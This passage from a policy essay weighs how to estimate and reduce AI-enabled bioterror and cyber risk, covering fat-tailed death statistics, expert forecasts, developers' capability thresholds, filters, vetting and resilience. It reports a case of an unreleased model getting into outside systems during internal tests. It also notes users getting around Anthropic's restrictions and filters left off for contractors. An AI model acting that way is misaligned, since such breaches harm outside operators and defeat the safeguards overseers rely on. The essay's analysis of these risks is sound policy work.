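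For wars above the main threshold of 145,000 deaths, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. Across six thresholds, the shadow mean was 1.85 to 2.88 times the recorded average. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb explains that a sample gives a less noisy estimate of the tail exponent than of the average, so it is better to estimate the exponent first and calculate the average from it.

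Suppose that attacks follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1, starting at ten deaths, and that no attack can kill more than 10 million people. Each tenfold range of attack sizes, such as 10 to 100 deaths, then adds about 23 deaths to the average, and the six ranges up to 10 million give a true average of about 138. In a record of 100 attacks, usually only about one kills more than 1,000 people, so most of the upper ranges are empty. The typical record averages about 64 deaths, less than half the true figure.

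A researcher who fitted a curve to those 100 attacks would typically estimate the exponent to within about 0.1. An estimate of 0.9 gives an average of 268, and an estimate of 1.1 gives 82. The fitted average is less likely to be far too low than the simple average, but it is still very uncertain.

It also depends on the ceiling, which the record of attacks cannot supply.

| Deaths in the largest possible attack | True average | Typical average of 100 recorded attacks |
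|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69 | about 60 |
| 10 million | 138 | about 64 |
| 8 billion | 205 | about 64 |

The maximum death toll of a war is the number of people alive, but the maximum for a terrorist attack is disputed. A sceptic might put it in the thousands, while Kaufman would put it at everyone alive, and the records would look almost the same whoever was right. So the shadow mean shows that a recorded average can be much too low, but it cannot show how bad the worst attack could be.

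### Expert forecasts

When the record is this thin, analysts ask experts for estimates. The 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the survey, adds that most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The estimate the experts gave for that future therefore already applied to the present, assuming they would have given the same answer once the test result was real.

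The institute's next survey found the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the Active Site results. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the three core tasks, but 5% did. Virologists overestimated the novices most and superforecasters least. Because forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's scores on a written test would rise but overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, it is hard to say in which direction their estimates of epidemic risk are likely to be wrong.

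When 65 of the forecasters returned after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change is sensible if most of the risk comes from people unlike the study's participants, but we would also expect it if forecasters were reluctant to abandon their estimates.

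The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. Averaging the forecasts would give more weight to the high ones than the median does, so the median can understate the group's estimate of expected harm, much as a typical record of attacks understates it.

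Nobody can check these estimates in a useful time. A forecaster who puts the annual risk at 0.3% and one who puts it at 1.5% both expect nearly every year to be quiet, and it would take about 200 quiet years to rule out 1.5%.

Older forecasts gave higher probabilities over shorter periods, which should make them easier to score, but their vague wording makes this difficult. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put a 50% chance on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Read literally, that forecast came true when al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out chemical attacks in 2007, but most readers would have imagined something much worse. A US commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted in 2008 that terrorists would "more likely than not" use such a weapon by the end of 2013. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* criticizes the commission for never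 explaining in its report how it arrived at that figure.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, examined the general problem for the Department of Defense in *Rare Events* (2009). The report concludes that nobody can validate a model that predicts events that have not happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". It finds no credible method for anticipating terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. People's behaviour is hard to model, and attackers adapt to the defences that a model recommends.

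JASON saw one possible approach, borrowed from the study of earthquakes. Seismologists cannot predict a particular earthquake, but small ones are common and their frequency falls with size in a regular way, so engineers extend that pattern to estimate how often a region should expect a large one. For terrorism, this means choosing a model that predicts frequent small attacks, checking it against them, and extending it to large ones. JASON tried this with the fatality curve of Clauset and colleagues and calculated about a 7% chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 in the following decade. No such attack happened, but that does little to test the estimate, since it was the likely outcome whether the chance was 7% or 0.1%.

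The method works only if large attacks have the same causes as small ones, and JASON warned that this assumption may be false without anyone being able to tell. If one kind of attack is extremely destructive but so rare that it has not yet occurred, the curve would underestimate the largest attacks. JASON's example was a terrorist nuclear weapon, but Kaufman's careful extremists would be another. Evidence about ordinary attackers cannot rule out a group that has no attacks in the record.

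### Writing scenarios and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess attacks that have not yet happened. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. The method is to write detailed scenarios that move events from the third group into the second, and then to estimate how likely and how damaging each one is.

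Their method has two separate teams. The first writes a specific account of a catastrophe, including the steps that lead to it. The second consists of underwriters, the people who work out for insurers how likely a loss is and how large it would be. They estimate the scenario's yearly probability and its damage if it happens. The organisers add the result to the estimates for events that have already occurred, publish the revised total, and begin again with a new scenario. For the imagined events,

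expected loss per year = sum over scenarios of (yearly probability × loss if it happens)

Suppose a scenario has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion. It adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who relies on the past record, and allows for only a quarter of this risk through general caution, underestimates the expected loss by $75 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues use Taleb's term, the Lucretius problem, for the habit of treating the worst past event as the worst possible one.

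The method is less speculative than its name suggests, because US law already requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks that the Treasury describes to them. The new part is doing this repeatedly for AI, with an independent team judging the probabilities.

Sceptics should welcome estimates from underwriters who had no part in writing the scenario. A vivid story can make an event seem likelier than it is, and the people who wrote it may be the worst judges of its probability. Independent underwriters can decide that the probability is close to zero. A detailed scenario also lists the steps that must all succeed, so experts can ask which barrier would stop the attacker and whether that barrier depends on the attacker's lack of skill.

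The arrangement fails if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. Carpenter and colleagues show that one badly inflated estimate could then push the total high enough that a regulator would prohibit or delay a technology, and that this is more likely in the early rounds. They also acknowledge that writers may keep returning to familiar kinds of disaster, that malicious people could learn from the scenarios, and that the writers will fail to imagine some events.

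The mathematics has two weaknesses for this question. First, it assumes that the average loss is finite. With a heavy tail, a few scenarios can dominate the total, so the estimate may change greatly whenever someone adds a worse one. Second, it assumes that catastrophes occur independently at a steady rate, but Carpenter and colleagues expect real ones to cluster, for instance after attackers learn a new method.

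Above all, the underwriters' figures remain judgements about events that nobody has seen, so JASON's objection still applies. The proposal makes the hidden assumptions visible, which would help people see where they disagree. *Validating Terrorism Risk Assessment Models* addresses the same difficulty by proposing a special definition of validation for models of unobserved attacks. Neither approach can confirm that a probability of one in 1,000 is right.

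### What does carry over to capable attackers

JASON recommended breaking the problem into smaller pieces that researchers can test. The barrier argument is strongest here, because some findings about barriers hold for every attacker, however capable.

In the five-barrier example, 590 capable attackers and 27 others got past all five barriers. Suppose defenders add a sixth that also stops 80% of ordinary attackers. If skill helps attackers pass it, as with the other five, capable attackers pass 90% of the time and about 536 of the 617 people get through. If it stops 80% of attackers regardless of skill, about 123 get through. Both versions would score the same in a test on average attackers, so a high failure rate among them can bound the worst case only if the rate stays high as skill rises.

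To find out, researchers would have to measure how the pass rate changes with the tester's skill, and spend most of their effort on the best testers they can recruit. The 3 ÷ n rule is more useful here than for the historical record, because tests accumulate faster than years. If 300 independent attempts by highly skilled testers all failed, the pass rate for people like them would probably be below 1%. Repeated attempts by the same few people would be weaker evidence, and a real attacker might think of a method that no tester tried.

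The survey by Williams and colleagues suggests how much such barriers might reduce the risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if governments also required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, and AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards. But these are forecasts of how well the measures would work. Model safeguards probably protect better against novices than against experts, and nobody has published a measurement of how much the protection from screening depends on the attacker's skill.

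Measures that limit harm after an attack has begun are more likely to work equally well against all attackers. Vaccines already in wide use work this way, and how quickly hospitals notice an outbreak does not depend on who released the virus. Righetti's model treats the later stages of an attack the same way, so halving the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, through better public health, would halve the model's total risk whoever the attackers were.

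This is an assumption of the model, but a capable attacker might choose an agent that has no vaccine. Someone would have to measure how quickly health systems detect unfamiliar diseases, how long new vaccines or treatments take to reach people, and how many deaths each delay adds. Natural outbreaks and drills can supply much of this evidence without any data about terrorists. For cyberattacks, the equivalent is how long a hospital or power company takes to restore its systems from backups that the attacker cannot reach.

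The usual statistics would not show the value of such measures, so an official who judged them by recorded deaths would conclude that they had done nothing. In the hypothetical power law, lowering the ceiling from 10 million deaths to 10,000 halves the true average, from 138 deaths to 69, but hardly changes the typical record of 100 attacks.

Physical limits can provide the ceiling needed to calculate the shadow mean. JASON notes that an earthquake's energy is limited, so the curve that describes small earthquakes must eventually break down. For a poison or a disease that does not spread between people, the limit depends on how much material a group can make and how many people it can expose. Analysts would need to measure the largest amounts that realistic groups could produce and check whether AI raises them. A cyberattack cannot disable more machines than share the weakness it exploits,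 so analysts would need to measure how many critical systems run the same software.

For contagious diseases, the only certain limit is the number of people who can catch them, which is too high to be reassuring. Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean for large wars was 36.9 million deaths even with the world's population as the ceiling, and it rose only to 40.4 million when they raised the ceiling to 9 billion. A ceiling helps the barrier argument only if it is low enough to remove the upper bands, and for some agents it is not.

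Trials could also say more about capable attackers if researchers recruited by skill and persistence and reported each group separately. Imagine a trial with 50 beginners, 50 science graduates and 50 experienced laboratory biologists. None of the beginners completes the task, two of the graduates do, and so do 20 of the biologists. The overall success rate is about 15%, which describes none of the three groups. If 90% of would-be attackers are beginners, 9% are graduates and 1% are biologists, the expected success rate among attackers is

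0.90 × 0% + 0.09 × 4% + 0.01 × 40% = 0.76%

The biologists account for slightly more than half of the total. But no successes among 50 beginners is consistent with a true success rate of up to 6%, which would add 5.4 percentage points, far more than the other two groups combined. Showing that beginners contribute less than the biologists would require testing about 700 beginners. The tail argument has a similar gap, because showing that a few capable people account for most of the risk also requires showing that the many others have a success rate very close to zero. The claim would be easier to support if the biologists' attacks were larger.

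Besides measuring success rates, researchers running such a trial would have to estimate how real attackers are distributed among the groups, probably from case files. They would also have to let some participants continue for a year. Active Site's trial lasted only eight weeks, and in Righetti's model the few graduates who persist for a year account for most of the group's successes. Finally, they would have to recruit enough very able people to see whether success keeps rising with skill or levels off. If it levelled off well below 100% among the best participants, that would be evidence about the worst case, at least for the harmless substitute task in the trial. If it was still rising in the most skilled group, the trial could not show how much better the most capable attackers would do.

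## What the tail argument does and does not justify

Someone can accept the tail argument, that a few capable attackers account for most of the expected harm, and still reject the policies that others base on it. Restricting an AI model makes sense only if AI adds to that harm and the restriction would hinder the attackers who cause it.

### Libraries, biology degrees and the counterfactual test

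Critics can object that the tail argument proves too much. Libraries and university biology courses help everyone who uses them, including the rare person who wants to kill on a large scale. If a small chance of helping that person justified restricting AI, it would also justify restricting libraries and biology courses. The argument would apply especially strongly to biology degrees. On Righetti's figures, every 10,000 additional biology PhDs would add about 200 expected deaths a year, yet few people would close doctoral programmes for that reason.

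Governments have tried this kind of restriction before. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that at first would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software because it thought encryption would help criminals hide, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the export restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

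The usual reply is a counterfactual test, which counts only the harm that would not have happened without AI:

added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm with the best other tools

In the invented example, a small rise in the capable actors' chance of success adds 2,000 expected deaths to the 20,000 they would cause without AI. Only the added 2,000 are a reason to restrict AI. By the same test, a library adds little harm, because a reader who cannot find a fact there can find it in another library or online. Trials that use the internet as the comparison, such as those run by Anthropic, also measure what AI adds.

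The test works less well for biology degrees, because a doctorate gives people abilities they would not otherwise have, probably more than any current model could. Most people accept the added risk because trained biologists also make vaccines and treat diseases, and because students spend years among supervisors who might notice something wrong. So even a model that clearly adds expected harm may be worth releasing, and anyone arguing for restricting it has to weigh the benefits ordinary users would lose.

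The result also depends on the baseline. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes a 2025 threshold in which OpenAI measures help to novices against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because small increases compound. Suppose a developer instead compared each new model with the one before, and five releases in a row each raised an attacker's chance of success by 10%. Each release would look minor, but together they would raise the chance by 61%.

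Comparing a model with its competitors causes a similar problem, because every company can truthfully claim that its own model adds little to what others already sell. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) therefore estimates both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models and the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

### When expected harm has no finite value

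A more technical objection is that a heavy enough tail makes expected harm useless for comparing policies. If harm follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1 or less and no upper limit, its average is infinite. Every policy that leaves some chance of an attack then has the same infinite expected harm, so a careful policy ranks no higher than a reckless one.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this can follow from fairly ordinary assumptions. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, combines two ideas. First, limited evidence produces heavy tails. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, someone estimating the curve's width from a short record must allow for its being wider than it looks, which makes the estimated probability of extreme outcomes much higher. Second, people value an extra dollar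 more as they get poorer. If a catastrophe could reduce their income almost to nothing, the value of a dollar saved for that situation has no upper limit.

Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe that halves income n times is proportional to 1/n², and that each halving doubles the value of an extra dollar. A catastrophe of n halvings then adds an amount proportional to 2ⁿ/n² to the expected value of a dollar saved. That expression is about 1.3 at five halvings, 10 at ten and 2,600 at twenty. The total grows without limit, so people who followed the calculation would give up almost anything today for a little protection against the worst cases. If the probability instead fell tenfold with each halving, the contributions would shrink quickly and the total would be finite.

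Weitzman was writing about climate change, but his point about limited evidence applies at least as well to terrorism, where the record of large attacks is very short. The standard reply is that harm has an upper limit. Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation. The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions, such as when the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

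Expected deaths are always finite because an attack cannot kill more people than are alive. But like the shadow mean, they can depend heavily on the assumed maximum death toll. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's tail exponent of 0.5 and a curve that starts at one death, the average attack kills about 200 people if the maximum is 10,000 and about 179,000 if it is 8 billion.

Some comparisons hold despite this uncertainty. A measure that prevents a tenth of all attacks, whatever their size, cuts expected harm by a tenth under either ceiling. One that prevents only attacks with fewer than 10,000 deaths cuts it by half under the low ceiling but by less than a thousandth under the high one. So a government can use expected harm to choose between two measures that work in the same way, but not to decide how much to spend, or whether to prefer a measure against small attacks to one against large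 ones, until someone has settled how bad the worst attack could be.

The tail argument better supports decisions about what to study. Anthropic used it this way in the February report, prioritizing biological agents that could cause a pandemic because the expected harm is substantial even if attempts are rare. It gave chemical weapons less priority, reasoning that an attacker would need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe and that the authorities could detect some of them first.

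### Attackers who switch models

Even if AI adds to the harm, restricting one company's model may not reduce it. A capable attacker can use another company's model or an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run and modify. Kapoor and Narayanan write that hostile states can catch up with the best models within months. They also write that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, but they give no data for this. If they are right, restrictions would mostly affect ordinary users, who have no reason to look for a substitute.

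Restrictions that keep attackers a few months behind the frontier still have some value. Suppose that the danger from the best model an attacker can get doubles every year. Keeping attackers six months behind the frontier then reduces the danger by 29%. The reduction is 16% for a three-month lag and 50% for a one-year lag. If models stopped becoming more dangerous, the benefit would disappear as soon as open models caught up. The delay helps more if defenders use it, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

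These figures assume that an open model is as useful to attackers as a restricted one of the same general ability, which nobody has shown. The trained biologists in Anthropic's misuse cases took some trouble to get around its restrictions, which suggests that they did not consider the alternatives equally good. Switching also takes skill, because someone has to run the open model and, if its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests, modify it. This barrier therefore protects better against novices than against the skilled attackers in the tail.

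The burden on ordinary users is easier to document. Anthropic filters questions about biology and cybersecurity in the public version of its strongest model. It acknowledged in the model's June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce such mistakes, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could be used for harm.

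Most of the sessions a filter stops are harmless because attackers are so rare. If one session in a million comes from an attacker and a filter stops 1% of all sessions, it interrupts about 10,000 harmless sessions for each attacker, even if it catches every attacker. Cutting those interruptions by 85% would leave 1,500. Either number might be acceptable if the filter stops someone who would otherwise have killed thousands of people, but not if that person just switches to another model.

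Cruder restrictions burden more people. The forum post *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026) describes how the US government used its export-control powers to restrict foreign access to Claude Fable and Mythos after concerns that their safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it had to restrict access for everyone.

### Where companies draw the line

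OpenAI separates novices from experts much as Anthropic does with CB-1 and CB-2, its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The table compares the two companies' thresholds.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, to make or obtain known weapons and use them | Filters, vetting of exempt users, rewards for finding weaknesses, protection against theft |
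| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams, by replacing the scarce specialists they would need for a new weapon | Anthropic judges that none of its models has reached it |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training, to make known threats | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, to develop highly dangerous new threats | Safeguards during development as well |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards during development at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release the model. This matters for the tail argument because filters on a released product do not stop an employee from misusing a model inside the company or a spy from stealing it.

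OpenAI's thresholds may change. The company rated its earlier models High in cybersecurity, but has since announced that it cannot rule out Critical abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal tests in August 2026, and that the company paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began rewriting its safety rules.

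If the tail argument is right, much of the added risk should come from models between Anthropic's two tiers, which help skilled teams without replacing any specialist. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its best model could not yet help well-resourced groups make new weapons. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 was still below CB-2 but could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

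An earlier version of the policy might have covered this. According to Anthropic's log (2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026 to match more closely the threat it was concerned about. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new definition covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce experts, not other ways it could help.

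Anthropic restricted potentially dangerous biology research on Mythos 5.1, as it had on Mythos 5, although it judged that neither model had reached its CB-2 threshold. But it is hard to tell what evidence would change that judgement. In tests of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the work teams did with the model would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for another recent Anthropic model. However, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is below CB-2 but wants Anthropic to explain what score would have put it above.

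### One model, two versions

Anthropic also gives different users different levels of access. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing biomedical research or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, a weaker model answers the questions that Fable's safeguards flag. In most applications, this is Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. A student whose harmless question is flagged therefore usually gets a weaker answer instead of none.

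Vetting keeps novices away from the least restricted version of a model, but it lets in trained people at respected institutions, the group that most worries defenders of the tail argument. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, this kind of institutional check would probably have approved the attacker.

The size of the vetted group therefore matters a lot. Anthropic disclosed in its February report that one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's filters and that most other exemptions went to a few hundred users. If 10,000 exempt users attempted attacks at the rate Righetti assumes for biology PhDs, we would expect one attempt about every 330 years. With a million users, we would expect one about every three years, though most attempts would fail. Anthropic now exempts individual employees who can show a need, instead of whole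 organisations, which keeps the list shorter. A separate version for the US government is open to anyone with the right security clearance and access to classified networks, and millions of people hold such clearances.

Safeguards also fail through ordinary mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month period in which the company's filters did not cover its contractors' conversations, so contractors would have needed no skill to get past them.

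### Restricting access or building resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Governments that tried to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading would need ever stricter rules, and a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could make all of those rules ineffective.

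Kapoor and Narayanan take their main evidence from computer security. After the first internet worms spread, companies paid people to report weaknesses, repaired their software faster and tested it automatically. Nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

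The comparison with biology is weaker, because a company can repair a software flaw in days but nobody can repair people's immune systems that quickly. Anthropic says it prioritises biological weapons partly because strong defences against them are hard to build. Most of the measures Kapoor and Narayanan propose for biology, such as screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, are meant to prevent attacks, so their value depends on whether they also stop skilled attackers.

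The table gives a rough judgement of whom each measure would hinder, assuming that it works as intended.

| Measure | Novices | Capable outsiders | Vetted insiders | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on models open to everyone | Strongly | Weakly, if they can switch models | Not if exempt | Weakly |
| Vetting for less restricted models | Strongly | Partly | Only if checks reveal intent | Partly |
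| Protecting models against theft | Strongly | Strongly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Limits on releasing open-weight models | Strongly | Partly, if all leading developers comply | Weakly | Weakly |
| Screening of DNA orders | Strongly | Partly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Faster outbreak detection, treatment and software repair | About equally | About equally | About equally | Somewhat less |

The entries for theft are based on Anthropic's own claim that its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, except sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. The last row rests on the assumption, also made in Righetti's model, that the later stages of an attack do not depend on who started it.

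Filters on general access are most effective against novices, so the best argument for them is novice uplift, including Amodei's worry about the disturbed loner. Someone who thinks a few experts pose most of the risk has more reason to fund the measures in the last row and to care who gets into the vetted group. Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for resilience leads to the same conclusion, although they reject the tail argument's reasoning about expected harm.

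Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a weakness of resilience is that it needs many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, and they think the US government is bad at organising this. Restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to impose. A fair comparison would therefore be between restrictions that can be evaded and the limited resilience that governments will actually fund.

As a middle course, Ben_N proposes controlling the physical steps first, giving defenders early access to the strongest models, releasing models in stages, and setting stricter conditions for open weights because a developer cannot withdraw them. Ben_N is most worried about state programmes, small motivated teams with laboratory access and compromised insiders, and accepts that early access for defenders could give some of them access too. Controls on physical steps work only while an attack takes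 weeks and needs materials that someone can monitor. If causing a catastrophe ever became cheap, fast and possible with ordinary equipment, Ben_N thinks only far more intrusive surveillance might stop it, but considers this scenario very unlikely in the near term.
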